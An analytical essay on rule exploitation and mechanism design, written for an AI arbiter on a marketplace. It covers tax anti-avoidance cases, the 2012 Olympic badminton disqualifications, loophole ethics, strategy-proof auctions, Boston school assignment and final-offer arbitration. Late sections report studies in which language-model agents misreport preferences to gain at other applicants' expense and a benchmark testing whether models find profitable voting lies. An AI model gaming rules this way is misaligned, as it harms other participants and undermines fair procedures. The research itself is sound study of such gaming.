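The test in Emsland-Stärke comes closest to examining the trader's intentions. The case summary *Halifax plc etc v Commissioners of Customs and Excise* quotes a passage warning against this. It says judges should look for an economic justification other than tax, and should not confuse that with what the participants personally intended. Canada has changed its test to catch more transactions. Under the old test, a transaction escaped if its primary purpose was a genuine one other than the tax benefit. The new test applies to transactions from January 1, 2024, according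 to *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Trotta, 2025).

Suppose a company moves its warehouse and expects two thirds of the gain to come from cheaper rent and one third from a regional tax break. Under Halifax, the rent explains the move, so there is no abuse, and the result would have been the same under the old Canadian test. Under the new Canadian test, the tax break may well be one of the main purposes, so the company's defence depends on whether the move serves the aim of the tax break. The move probably does if the warehouse really operates in the region.

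American judges have disagreed about whether a motive to avoid tax counts against a transaction. *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023) compares two appeals court opinions. In *Gregory* (1934), the court considered it irrelevant that a transaction was "an elaborate scheme to get rid of income taxes" if the result was what the statute intended. The taxpayer still lost, because the result was not what the statute intended. In 2001, another appeals court wrote that a transaction with real economic effects must still be disregarded if it has no business purpose and its motive is tax avoidance.

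The *Gregory* view is better for an arbiter. Nearly everyone who files a refund claim does so mainly to get a refund, so wanting the benefit can't distinguish gaming from honest use. The Halifax approach to evidence also suits an AI system, which can examine files and account histories but can't reliably tell what a party intended.

### Six questions about one move

1. What did the party gain? The arbiter compares the result with what the party would have got without the move. If the two are the same, there is nothing to investigate.
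2. Did the wording allow it? If the party broke the rule or lied, the arbiter can deal with an ordinary breach or a fraud. If the wording has several reasonable readings, choosing the favourable one is not misconduct.
3. What is the rule for? The operator's published reasons are the best evidence, followed by neighbouring rules and the cases the rule plainly covers. The arbiter shouldn't invent a purpose after seeing who would win.
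4. Does the move defeat that purpose? An unexpected use of a rule may still serve its aim.
5. Does the move have a point apart from the benefit? One check is whether a sensible party would have done the same thing if the rule gave no advantage.
6. Who bears the cost? It may fall on the opponent, on other claimants, on the operator or on nobody.

A move is exploitation if it defeats a rule's purpose, brings a gain that the rule's wording allows, and has no real point apart from that gain. The arbiter should also ask who lost by the move and how much, to see who has a grievance and how much a mistake would matter. If nobody the rule protects has lost anything, the arbiter should reconsider whether the move defeated the rule's purpose.

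An arbiter should judge carefully whether a move breaks a rule's wording. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) audited the airline and retail policies in a test of AI agents and found 17 places where the text was ambiguous or did not cover a case. Evaluators could unfairly blame an agent for choosing a defensible reading because they had recorded only one as correct. An arbiter can wrongly blame a buyer in the same way. A move can also break a rule's wording without defeating its purpose, which *Blind Refusal* (2026) distinguishes from evasion. Its example is a worker who takes a wheelchair user out through an emergency-only door during a fire drill because the accessible route is blocked. Such a move calls for an exception and is not gaming.

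A move's purpose, apart from the benefit it brings, needn't be noble, but it has to be more than a way to get that benefit. According to the case summary *Emsland-Starke GmbH v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas*, the circular route in that case had no goal except the benefit. A seller who picks the cheaper of two couriers does have a separate purpose, because the parcel has to be delivered either way.

### The badminton pairs who tried to lose

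At the 2012 London Olympics, badminton used a group stage for the first time. The top two pairs in each women's doubles group went through to the quarter-finals, and the organisers had decided in advance which group positions would meet. Then a Danish pair unexpectedly beat Tian Qing and Zhao Yunlei of China, the world's second-ranked pair. As Rin explains in *Round Robin, a cycle of controversies?*, this put the winners of Group A on course to meet Tian and Zhao in the semi-finals, while the runners-up would be in the other half of the draw.

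Two pairs that had already qualified, Wang Xiaoli and Yu Yang of China and Jung Kyung-eun and Kim Ha-na of South Korea, then played each other for first place in Group A. Both pairs tried to lose, serving into the net and hitting routine shots out. No rally in the opening game lasted more than four shots. The Koreans won 21–14, 21–11. Later that evening, Ha Jung-eun and Kim Min-jung of South Korea did the same against Greysia Polii and Meiliana Jauhari of Indonesia, who were also trying to lose, in Group C, where finishing second meant avoiding the top Chinese pair. The Independent reported that a referee disqualified the players in one match and then revoked the decision.

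The next day the sport's governing body, the Badminton World Federation (BWF), disqualified all four pairs. According to the BWF's *London 2012* (2012), it relied on two clauses of the players' code of conduct, clause 4.5 on "not using one's best efforts to win a match" and clause 4.16 on conduct that is clearly abusive or detrimental to the sport. The BWF rejected the Koreans' appeals, the Indonesians withdrew theirs, and the Chinese pair did not appeal. Pairs from Australia, Canada, Russia and South Africa replaced the disqualified pairs. The Canadians, who had lost all three of their group matches, reached the semi-finals, and the Russians won bronze.

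Judged by the six questions, this was fairly clearly exploitation. The pairs stood to gain an easier path to a medal. The format let a pair lose and still advance, but the code of conduct prohibited losing on purpose. The group stage was supposed to rank pairs by strength, and a match that both sides want to lose reveals almost nothing about which is stronger. Serving into the net had no purpose apart from influencing the draw, whereas resting an injured player would have had a separate purpose. Spectators who had bought tickets were harmed, as was any pair that would have faced a harder draw as a result.

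Clause 4.5 banned the conduct outright, so the BWF didn't have to define what counts as exploiting a loophole. Rin also describes a clearer example of gaming, by the South Korean team at the 2008 Thomas Cup, a men's team competition. The team fielded singles players in doubles and doubles players in singles, apparently to finish last in its group and avoid China until the final. The BWF found no evidence that anyone had deliberately lost a match. A team that tries hard with the wrong players doesn't breach a duty to try hard, so an arbiter would have to ask why it chose that line-up.

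Critics blamed the organisers for the London scandal. In *Badminton scandal*, Gill (2012) argued that something is wrong with a game in which the best tactics for winning gold get players disqualified. In HuffPost's *Badminton and the Science of Rule Making*, the academics Jason Hartline and Robert Kleinberg wrote that the athletes were trying their best to win a medal, and that losing a match should never improve a team's chance of winning the tournament. The BWF also had reason to expect the problem. After the 2008 Thomas Cup, according to Rin, it held the knockout draw after the group stage in later group competitions, but it left the loophole open for the Olympic doubles. The Christian Science Monitor's *Olympics*, though, supported the disqualifications.

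The critics are right about the format, but the pairs still knew they had a duty to try. An organiser's mistake can justify a lighter sanction, and it certainly justifies changing the rules. But a deliberately lost match is still not a real contest, and the organiser doesn't have to let the result stand.

In November 2012 the BWF kept the group stage but announced a second draw for the runners-up. The Hindu quotes the BWF's secretary-general, Thomas Lund, as saying that this would "eliminate any player's thoughts about actively trying to lose", but losing could still help occasionally. Under the format that the BWF's *Mechanics of the Olympic Draw* (2016) describes for Rio, each group winner went into a different quarter of the draw, and the remaining pairs filled the spaces by lot. If the best pair in the tournament finished second in its group, it could meet the winner of another group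 in the quarter-finals, but not another runner-up. However, a pair that lost on purpose could no longer pick its opponent, and would certainly face a group winner next.

### Wikipedia's guideline and the use of warnings

Wikipedia's guideline on gaming the system covers disputes between volunteer encyclopedia editors, so it is closer to everyday platform disputes than tax law is. It defines gaming as deliberately misusing policy or process for personal advantage at the expense of other editors or the community. Its examples include arguing from the wording of a policy to defeat its principles, blocking a consensus by repeating a rejected view, and "borderlining", or habitually staying just inside a limit so that misconduct is hard to prove. An editor who is borderlining might push the same changes for months without ever exceeding the limit of three reversals in a day.

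Wikipedia's guideline puts more weight on intent than Halifax does. Misusing a policy through a genuine mistake is not gaming, and similar conduct without evidence of bad intent usually isn't either. To find out which it is, an administrator issues a clear warning, which gives someone who made a mistake a chance to correct it. Carrying on after the warning, or finding a new way to cause the same disruption, is evidence of bad faith.

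An arbiter can use both approaches for different decisions. To refuse a benefit, it needs only a finding about the move. The European Court of Justice held in both cases that repaying an undue benefit is not a penalty, and in Halifax it told authorities to restore the situation that would have existed without the abusive transactions. Before calling a party a cheat, which is a finding about the person, the arbiter should have evidence that the party knew what it was doing. Warnings are an easy way to get this evidence, but they do little about a buyer who makes one large claim and never returns.

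### Is it wrong to use a loophole?

Parties caught using a loophole often reply that the rule-maker could have closed it. The firm of eighteen people that split into two firms of nine to qualify for a fund's small-firm grants could argue that any blame belongs to the fund, which chose the words and could have added "including linked companies". The firm could add that it had no part in drafting the rules and promised only to follow them, and that if it must also guess at unwritten aims, it can never be sure whether it is complying.

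The Westminster principle in tax law gives this argument some support. It lets people arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as the law allows, though anti-avoidance rules limit it. *GAAR and The Westminster Principle* explains that under Canada's rule, technical compliance does not always protect an arrangement.

The legal scholar Leo Katz defends loophole users on different grounds. Loopholes are usually explained as a mismatch between a rule's wording and its purpose. In *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, Katz points out that devout people get round religious commandments too. For example, a lender barred from charging interest buys an object from the borrower, who agrees to buy it back later at a higher price. Believers who do this presumably don't think that God worded the commandment carelessly. *A Theory of Loopholes* bases another explanation on Arrow's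 theorem, a result in voting theory. Katz concludes from the theorem that any reasonable voting rule can be manipulated through the order of the votes.

Suppose three committee members rank three plans as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. One majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. A chair who wants A puts B against C first, and then the winner, B, against A. A chair who wants C starts with A against B. Neither chair breaks a rule or exploits bad drafting. Katz thinks all legal rules are open to manipulation in the same way, and that a lawyer who uses a loophole deserves no more criticism than the chair.

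Katz's argument that loopholes are unavoidable undermines the simpler argument that parties may use any loophole the rule-maker left open. If the rule-maker could not have closed them all, its failure to do so is a poor excuse for using them. This holds even without Katz's theory, because a loophole is easy to close once someone has found it, but nobody can list them all in advance. Finding them is also getting easier for the parties. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) used a language model to search earlier versions of real regulations for legal ways to obtain outsized payoffs, and checked its finds against the amendments that regulators later made. A marketplace that tried to forbid every such move in advance would end up with rules that ordinary buyers couldn't read.

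Harm to third parties is a stronger reply. Even if the fund loses its right to complain because it drafted the rule badly, a real nine-person firm can still complain when the grant money runs out, since that firm did not write the rule either. Katz's example of a debtor who moves his savings into a house that creditors can't seize has the same problem, because the creditors bear the loss.

Honest parties rely on the rules, and that supports both sides. Small firms decided whether to apply on the understanding that the money was for small firms. But honest applicants also rely on the wording, and the court in Halifax held that rules with financial consequences must be especially certain. Canada makes some allowance for this by exempting taxpayers from its anti-avoidance penalty if they reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about an almost identical transaction.

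*The letter versus the spirit of the law* (Garcia, Chen and Gordon, 2014) found that people can hold someone culpable for violating the spirit of a law even when that person has not technically broken it. This can't prove that loophole users deserve blame, but it suggests that an arbiter that always sides with the wording will look unfair to many of the people it serves.

A party deserves no blame for choosing a reasonable reading of unclear words, for copying something the operator has approved, or for taking a benefit that harms only an operator who knew about the gap in the rules and left it open. When the benefit harms someone else, the operator's negligence may still spare the party a penalty, but it doesn't entitle the party to keep the benefit.

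### Four cases on the marketplace

A buyer who appeals every loss is acting legitimately. The buyer gains a second decision on each dispute, which the rules expressly allow. Appeals exist to correct mistakes, and they can do so even if the buyer doesn't choose them carefully. At the 30% reversal rate of platforms in the EU, a buyer who appealed ten losses would win about three. The marketplace pays for the extra reviews and sellers wait longer for their money, but both are ordinary consequences of offering an appeal. It would not be legitimate for the buyer to lose the appeal and then open a new dispute about the same parcel under another heading, because that would defeat the limit of one appeal.

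Suppose a marketplace requires a signature on delivery for orders of $200 or more, and accepts an ordinary courier scan below that. A seller asks the buyer of a $360 coffee machine to pay in two orders of $180, then ships it in one box without a signature. The wording allows this, since each order is under $200. But the rule exists to secure better proof of delivery when more money is at stake, and the buyer is paying $360 in total. If the box disappears, the buyer could lose that money, because the scan may be enough for the seller to win the dispute. There is no innocent reason to split one machine shipped in one box into two orders, so this is exploitation. The arbiter should treat the orders as one and ask for the signature.

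Canada's *Income Tax Act* treats electronic transfers of less than $10,000 each as a single transaction if they are made within 24 hours and total at least $10,000, and the business reporting them knows that they come from the same client. The rule applies whatever the client's reason for splitting the money. A marketplace that copied it should still let a seller show, for example, that two items left different warehouses on different days.

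Buyers can legitimately share a template complaint if each of them supplies their own facts. A template helps people who write badly or don't know which facts matter. If forty buyers received the same faulty kettle and each provides an order number, a delivery date and a photograph of the fault, the arbiter gets better complaints and nobody loses anything the rules protect. The arbiter shouldn't mark these complaints down for similar wording. If the template supplies the facts as well, so that a buyer reports a cracked lid without having looked at it, the complaint is false and the arbiter should treat it as possible fraud. The arbiter can usually tell the two apart by asking each buyer for a detail that the template can't supply.

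A party may withhold a document until the other side's deadline has passed. For example, a buyer has until March 10 to reply, and on March 11 the seller submits a courier's report dated March 3, which appears to show that the parcel arrived undamaged. The seller has gained evidence that the buyer can't answer, and the rules set no deadline for the seller's documents. This defeats the promise to hear both sides and harms the buyer. But the seller may have had a good reason for the timing. The courier may have taken a week to send the report, or the seller may not have understood that it mattered. The arbiter can't tell from the report's date when the seller received it.

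The current file isn't enough to decide whether the seller is exploiting the rules. The courier's email and the seller's history would help. One late document means little, but thirty late documents in forty disputes, nearly all filed the day after the buyer's deadline, would be hard to explain innocently. An unsure tax authority can let the taxpayer keep the benefit and spread the loss across the public. Here, one buyer would bear the whole loss. The arbiter can avoid that without accusing the seller by admitting the report and giving the buyer five more days to answer it.

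## Making honest claims the best strategy

Working out whether a party exploited the rules takes time, and the arbiter will sometimes get it wrong. For some kinds of decision, the operator can design the procedure so that a party gains nothing by misstating what it wants, and then the arbiter doesn't need to guess at motives.

### Strategy-proof procedures

Suppose the marketplace auctions the top advertising slot on its front page. The slot is worth $100 to one seller, $80 to a second and $30 to a third. If the winner pays its own bid, the first seller should bid less than $100, and how much less depends on what it expects the others to do. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the first seller can bid $100 and pay $80. Bidding more would change the result only if a rival had bid over $100, and then the first seller would pay more than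 the slot is worth to it. Bidding less wouldn't lower the price if it still won, and might lose it a slot it could have won for less than $100.

The second-price auction is strategy-proof, which means that no party can do better by misreporting what it wants, whatever the others do. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, write the condition as an inequality, which in slightly simpler notation is:

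uᵢ(f(tᵢ, P₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(f(qᵢ, P₋ᵢ))

Here tᵢ is party i's truthful report, qᵢ is anything else it could report, and P₋ᵢ is the list of everyone else's reports. The rule f turns reports into an outcome, and uᵢ is how much party i values that outcome. The inequality must hold for every party, every qᵢ and every P₋ᵢ. A party facing such a rule doesn't need an adviser or information about its rivals to decide what to report.

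### What the theorems rule out

If no strategy-proof rule produces the outcomes a designer wants, a more elaborate procedure, such as several rounds of offers, often can't produce them either. This follows from the revelation principle, a basic result in the theory of designing such procedures. Suppose that in some procedure g each party has a strategy sᵢ(tᵢ) that is best for it whatever the others do, where tᵢ is what the party wants. The designer can then build a simpler procedure, f(t₁, …, tₙ) = g(s₁(t₁), …, sₙ(tₙ)), in which the parties state what they want and the arbiter plays their best strategies for them. A party that lies to f makes the arbiter play a different strategy for it in g, which can't do better than its best one. So f is strategy-proof and produces the same outcomes as g.

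The revelation principle implies that if no strategy-proof rule gives a certain result, then neither does any procedure in which everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. The principle assumes that the arbiter uses the reports only as promised. A seller who tells the arbiter the lowest price it would accept has to trust that the arbiter won't propose exactly that price next.

Voting is the best-known case where the search for a rule that makes honesty the best strategy fails. Suppose five jurors choose a remedy for a buyer, the remedy with the most votes wins, and ties go to a refund. Two jurors want a refund and two want a replacement. The fifth prefers a repair, then a replacement, then a refund. If everyone votes honestly, the buyer gets a refund on the tie-break, the fifth juror's last choice. She can get her second choice by voting for a replacement instead.

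Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that changing the voting rule can't remove this problem altogether. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from any set of voters' rankings without using chance, where each of at least three options can win. The only such rule under which no voter can ever gain by lying is a dictatorship, which always picks the same voter's first choice. Under every other rule of this kind, a voter can gain by lying in at least one election, but the theorem doesn't show how common those elections are.

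Each condition in the theorem suggests a way around it. With two options, majority rule is strategy-proof, because voting for the option you like less can only help that option win. But then whoever picks the two options has a good deal of power, as the committee chair in Katz's example did. The arbiter could also draw one juror at random and follow her first choice, which gives nobody a reason to lie, though an eccentric juror will sometimes decide the case. The theorem also assumes that voters might rank the options in any order, and the most useful way around it is available when their preferences are more limited. Strategy-proof rules exist for auctions, where all bidders prefer to pay less, and for assigning school places, where an applicant usually cares only about which place she gets.

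### One seat each at three schools

Schools A, B and C have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 prefer A, then B, then C. Student 3 prefers B, then A, then C. School A's priority order is student 1, then 2, then 3, and school B's is student 2, then 1, then 3. School C's order makes no difference here.

The Boston procedure, also called immediate acceptance, fills as many seats as it can from first choices before moving to second choices, and every acceptance is final. If all three students list their true preferences, students 1 and 2 apply to A and student 3 applies to B. A takes student 1 and B takes student 3. In the next round, student 2 applies to B, where she has the highest priority, but the seat is already filled, so she ends up at C.

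Now suppose student 2 lists B first. She and student 3 both apply to B in the first round, and B admits student 2. Student 3 finds A full in the second round and goes to C. Student 2 has moved from her last choice to her second by misreporting.

Deferred acceptance makes every acceptance provisional until the end. With honest lists, A provisionally holds student 1 and rejects student 2, while B holds student 3. Student 2 then applies to B, which gives her the seat and rejects student 3. Student 3 applies to A, which keeps student 1, and then gets a seat at C. Student 2 therefore gets into B with an honest list.

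| Procedure | Student 2's list | Student 1 gets | Student 2 gets | Student 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | A, B, C (true) | A | C | B |
| Boston | B, A, C (false) | A | B | C |
| Deferred acceptance | A, B, C (true) | A | B | C |

Under deferred acceptance, student 2 doesn't hurt her chances at B by listing A first, because she has the same priority at B as if she had listed it first. No list could get her into A, since student 1 wants that seat and ranks above her there. The procedure is strategy-proof for students, however many students and schools there are.

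### Boston's change in 2005

Boston's public schools used the first procedure to assign more than 75,000 students between 1999 and 2005, according to *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008). Some families understood it well. The West Zone Parents Group, which had about 180 members, advised parents either to put a less popular school first or to follow a popular first choice with a "safe" second one. The district's own guide suggested considering less popular schools for a better chance of a "first choice" (quotation marks in the original).

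Officials still wanted proof that families were misreporting, which is hard to give without knowing their true preferences. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, found a mistake that was visible in the lists alone. If more students rank a school first than it has seats, it fills in the first round, so putting it second wastes the second choice. Many parents evidently knew this, because the Lyndon, a popular elementary school with 50 places, was the first choice of 151 students and the second choice of only 45.

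Other parents didn't know it. Of the 15,135 students in the study, 2,910 (19%) listed two oversubscribed schools first and second. The procedure gave 782 of these students no place at any school on their lists, and 63 of the 782 would have got one if they had left out the second school. In the ninth grade the share was much higher, at 46 of 204. The Timilty, a middle school open to the whole city, had 263 seats. It was the first choice of 618 students, so the other 536 who listed it second had no chance of getting in.

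The count of sixty-three students, less than half a percent of the total, includes only one kind of mistake, and only cases where one particular correction would have helped. Families could also lose by ranking a popular school first when they had little chance of getting in, and the lists can't show how many would have chosen differently if they had understood the odds.

Superintendent Thomas Payzant recommended the change mainly so that families could list their true choices without hurting their chances. He also argued that a strategy-proof procedure "levels the playing field" for parents who don't strategise or do it badly. The Boston School Committee adopted deferred acceptance in July 2005. The district had also considered top trading cycles, another strategy-proof procedure, in which students can in effect swap their priorities at different schools. This avoids a problem with deferred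 acceptance, which sometimes leaves two students each holding a seat the other would prefer. Payzant objected that a priority given because a sibling attends a school shouldn't be traded.

Pathak and Sönmez modelled the old procedure with some families who strategise well and others who list their true choices. They found that the honest students in effect lose their priority to the strategic ones at every school except their first choice. Strategic families can do at least as well as under deferred acceptance, provided they settle on the arrangement that suits them best. This may explain why the leader of the West Zone Parents Group testified against the change and asked instead for better information for parents.

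Not every honest family loses under the Boston procedure. In the example above, student 3 told the truth and got B because student 2 had also told the truth. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) proves that in large random markets where schools sort students into a few broad priority classes, many honest students prefer the Boston procedure and many strategic ones prefer deferred acceptance. So an operator that adopts a strategy-proof procedure can promise applicants that they won't need to guess what others are doing, but shouldn't promise that the procedure will help every honest applicant.

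An operator that allocates subsidised flats faces much the same choice and should be careful about how it measures success. When Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues ran the old elementary school lists through both procedures, the Boston procedure gave 77.9% of students their stated first choice and deferred acceptance gave 73.7%. The Boston procedure looks better here partly because families had given up on the schools they wanted before filling in the form. It is still common. *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024) lists versions of it in Chinese college admissions and in the school systems of Beijing, Barcelona and Charlotte, North Carolina.

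### When the award follows the claims

Students can want different schools, but in a dispute over money every buyer wants a larger award and every seller wants a smaller one. This makes strategy-proofness very restrictive. If two buyers with identical evidence would receive different awards because they claimed different amounts, both would file whichever claim paid more, regardless of what they had lost. A strategy-proof award therefore can't depend on the size of the buyer's claim.

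Many arbiters break this condition by looking for a compromise. Suppose the award is half the arbiter's own estimate E and half the midpoint between the buyer's claim B and the seller's offer S:

Award = E/2 + (B + S)/4

Each extra dollar the buyer claims adds 25 cents to the award. If the arbiter's estimate is $1,000, the buyer claims $1,100 and the seller offers $900, the award is $1,000. If the buyer claims $3,100 instead, the award rises to $1,500. The seller can bring it down to $1,275 by offering nothing, but can't offer less than that, while the buyer can always raise the award by claiming more.

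Capping claims at the price of the goods would stop the escalation, but every buyer would then claim the cap, and the arbiter would learn nothing from the figures. The arbiter could instead discount all claims to allow for exaggeration, but that would punish honest buyers. Compromise awards also make it harder for parties to settle before arbitration. *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2015) calls this the "chilling effect", which occurs because parties who expect the arbiter to split the difference take extreme positions.

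In most refund disputes, the simplest approach is for the arbiter to ignore both parties' figures and award its own estimate of the loss, based on the order record, the photographs and the price of a repair. The buyer then gains nothing by asking for more. But this works only if the arbiter can make a decent estimate. When a client and a designer disagree about the value of a half-finished website, they may know far more about it than the arbiter does.

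### Making the arbiter pick one side's figure

In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a figure and the arbiter must choose one of the two. The economist Carl Stevens proposed it in 1966. Major League Baseball adopted it for salary disputes, and some US states use versions of it for police officers and firefighters, who aren't allowed to strike.

Exaggerating now carries a cost, because an extreme figure is less likely to be chosen. Suppose neither side knows exactly what the arbiter will consider fair, but both believe it follows a normal distribution with median m and standard deviation σ. The buyer claims b, the seller offers s, and the arbiter picks whichever is closer to its own view. The buyer therefore wins if the arbiter's view is above the midpoint M = (b + s)/2. If H(M) is the probability that it falls below M, the expected award is:

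b(1 − H(M)) + sH(M)

Raising b by a dollar gains the buyer a dollar whenever the buyer wins, which happens with probability 1 − H(M). But it also moves the midpoint up by 50 cents. That lowers the chance of winning by h(M)/2, where h is the probability density, and each lost case costs b − s. At the buyer's best claim the gain and the loss are equal. The seller's best offer satisfies a matching condition:

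- Buyer: 1 − H(M) = (b − s)h(M)/2
- Seller: H(M) = (b − s)h(M)/2

The right-hand sides are the same, so H(M) must be one half, which makes the midpoint M the median m. Then b − s = 1/h(m). For a normal distribution, h(m) is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the two figures are σ√(2π), or about 2.5σ, apart, with the median halfway between them. Powers credits this result to Brams and Merrill (1983).

The format does limit exaggeration. With a median of $1,000 and σ of $200, the buyer should claim about $1,251 and the seller should offer about $749. If the buyer claims $1,500 instead, her chance of winning falls to about 27% and her expected award falls from $1,000 to about $949.

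However, final-offer arbitration is not strategy-proof, so an honest claim may not be a party's best one. If the buyer claims exactly $1,000, the fair figure, while the seller offers $749, she wins about 73% of the time, but her expected award is only about $933, which is $67 less than is fair. A party also needs to know m and σ to choose its best offer.

That is a serious drawback on the marketplace, where frequent sellers can learn both figures from their past disputes and most buyers have to guess. If a buyer asks for $3,000 because she assumes everyone haggles, the seller's $749 is almost certain to win. The format would give experienced sellers the kind of advantage well-informed parents had in Boston.

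A more predictable arbiter brings the two figures closer together. If σ is $50, they are about $1,063 and $937. In the first theoretical model of final-offer arbitration, Crawford showed in 1979 that it leads to the same outcome as conventional arbitration when both sides know the arbiter's view with certainty. Parties who can simulate a consistent AI arbiter's decisions in advance are close to that certainty, so the final-offer format adds little.

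### Evidence and objections

The derivation assumes that arbiters pick the offer closest to their own view. Farber and Bazerman (1984) tested this assumption in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* by having practising arbitrators decide twenty-five hypothetical cases, and the decisions strongly supported it. The arbitrators also seemed to have much the same idea of a fair award whether or not they were free to compromise. This is good evidence about arbitrators, but it doesn't show that parties choose their offers as the theory predicts.

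Final-offer arbitration is also supposed to encourage settlement, because both sides fear losing outright. The evidence for this is weaker. Bazerman and Farber used estimates of arbitrators' behaviour to calculate how much room for agreement two sides would have if they had the same expectations of the arbitrator. They found more room under conventional arbitration than under final-offer arbitration, the opposite of what one would expect if the fear of losing outright encouraged settlement.

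Fear affects the two sides unequally. *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (Farber, 1980) showed that the more risk-averse party makes the more reasonable offer and so wins more often. It wins more often only because it asks for less, so its higher win rate is not a reward for moderation. According to the same paper, negotiated settlements also tend to be worse for the risk-averse side. On the marketplace, the more risk-averse side would usually be the buyer, for whom $500 may be a month's savings, while the seller can spread its losses over hundreds of cases.

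The awards can be harsh as well. An arbiter that considers $1,000 fair has to choose between the parties' offers of $749 and $1,251, and must explain a decision that it thinks is wrong by $251. In *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, Fluet and Gabuthy (2014) used a model to show that parties spend less on misrepresentation under final-offer arbitration, but that the awards are less accurate. They concluded that conventional arbitration is better when accuracy is highly valuable. The arbitrator in their model takes into account that the parties have reasons to exaggerate, unlike an arbiter that mechanically splits the difference.

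When a dispute has several issues, the arbiter can pick a side on each issue separately or choose one party's whole package. Stevens warned that with packages the arbiter might have to choose between two unworkable extremes. Powers argues the opposite, using a model with two sums of money that both sides value equally. If each sum has a σ of $200 and the arbiter's views on the two have a correlation of 0.5, his formula puts each side's figure about $217 from the median on each issue, compared with $251 when the arbiter decides the issues separately. But many disputes don't fit this model because the two sides value the issues very differently. If a buyer wants a quick replacement and the seller mainly wants a bad review withdrawn, choosing one whole package may rule out a trade that both would have accepted.

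Final-offer arbitration is therefore best kept for disputes over one sum of money, between parties with similar experience, where the arbiter has no good way to calculate the amount. It might suit two companies arguing about the value of unfinished work, but it doesn't suit a first-time buyer with a broken kettle.

### Parties who misreport when honesty is safe

People often fail to use the honest strategy even when it is the best one. Rees-Jones (2018) found that a nontrivial share of applicants in the US system that matches new doctors to hospitals, which uses a form of deferred acceptance, submitted rankings that didn't fit their preferences. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites this finding as one of several signs that a guarantee is not much use to people who can't see why it holds. Some applicants may also not believe what the organisers tell them.

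A stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness, is meant to make the guarantee easy to see. At any point where a party might abandon the honest strategy, the worst result of staying with it must be at least as good as the best result of abandoning it. The second-price auction with sealed bids fails this test. An ascending auction, in which bidders drop out as the price rises, passes because a bidder only has to stay in until the price reaches what the item is worth to her. Deferred acceptance has no obviously strategy-proof version for some sets of school priorities, so the operator may have to rely on explaining the procedure well.

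Explanation can help a lot, at least with AI agents. Zhu and colleagues had four fairly old language models rank schools under deferred acceptance, and on average the models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Adding a short note that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate" reduced this to 0.2%. Asking the models to think about what other participants would do made their choices worse overall. The researchers picked models that still made mistakes, and more capable ones were already close to truthful, so the result may matter more for how operators write instructions than for what the best models can do. These results don't show whether the same note would help parents.

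Newer models often misreport their preferences when a procedure rewards it, but are mostly honest when it doesn't. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places, where every agent knew everyone's preferences. Under the Boston procedure, the agents often misreported, and those that did usually gained while other agents did worse. Under deferred acceptance, they told the truth about 95% of the time in two markets where people in an earlier experiment had done so about 55% of the time.

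Strategy-proofness alone didn't guarantee honest reports. Under top trading cycles, which is also strategy-proof, Gemini's rate of honest reports was mostly between 70% and 90%. GPT-5.2 was also less truthful when the researchers described the market as one for jobs rather than school or nursery places, although the rules were identical. Even so, the results strengthen the case for strategy-proof rules. In Boston the damage was limited because many families never learned to game the rules. An operator can no longer count on that if most applicants send an AI agent that works out the best list for them.

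### False facts and collusion

Strategy-proof procedures remove the reward for lying about what a party wants, but they rely on everything else in the file being true. Boston's priorities depended on where a family lived and whether a sibling attended the school. Suppose student 3 in the example gives a false address that puts him at the top of B's list. Deferred acceptance then assigns him to B and student 2 to C, even though every student listed their true preferences, so an arbiter still needs to check addresses.

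In a refund dispute, nearly everything that matters is a fact about what happened. The arbiter already knows that the buyer wants her money back. It needs to find out whether her kettle arrived cracked, and it can't do that just by combining the two sides' statements. The marketplace can use strategy-proof rules to allocate advertising slots or appointments with a human reviewer, and it can make its awards independent of the amounts claimed, but it has to rely on checking to establish what happened.

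Strategy-proofness also doesn't prevent collusion. It guarantees only that one party can't gain by lying while everyone else's reports stay fixed, so two parties who change their reports together can still gain. In the advertising auction, the first seller could pay the second $20 not to bid. The price would then fall from $80 to the third seller's $30, leaving the first seller $30 better off and the second $20, while the marketplace would lose $50. Similarly, a group of voters can gain by coordinating their ballots even if no member could gain by acting alone.

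### Complexity as protection

When no strategy-proof rule is available, as in most votes among three or more options, a designer might accept that profitable lies exist and hope that nobody can find them. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began studying how computationally hard it is to manipulate elections. Bartholdi and Orlin later showed that single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest candidate and transfers that candidate's votes, can be hard to manipulate in this sense.

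Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built a benchmark to measure whether language models can find such lies. It contains 600 small elections with five voters and three to five candidates, under five voting rules. In exactly half of them, the model's voter could get a better result by misreporting. The model is given everyone else's ballots, and a program checks every ballot the voter could cast to find which ones would improve the voter's result. The paper gives scores for simple strategies but none for language models, although the planned experiment includes 9,600 responses from four of them.

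| Strategy | Success where a profitable lie exists |
|---|---|
| Always vote honestly | 0% |
| Cast a random valid ballot | 22% |
| Check every possible ballot | 100% |

The last row follows from the design, but it matters most to an operator. With five candidates, a voter has at most 120 possible rankings, and an ordinary computer can test them all almost instantly. With ten candidates there are about 3.6 million, which is still manageable. A party's model doesn't need to reason its way to the right ballot if it can write a short program to search for it, which current coding models can easily do. Complexity also didn't protect against luck. Random ballots succeeded most often, 30% of the time, under instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of single transferable vote.

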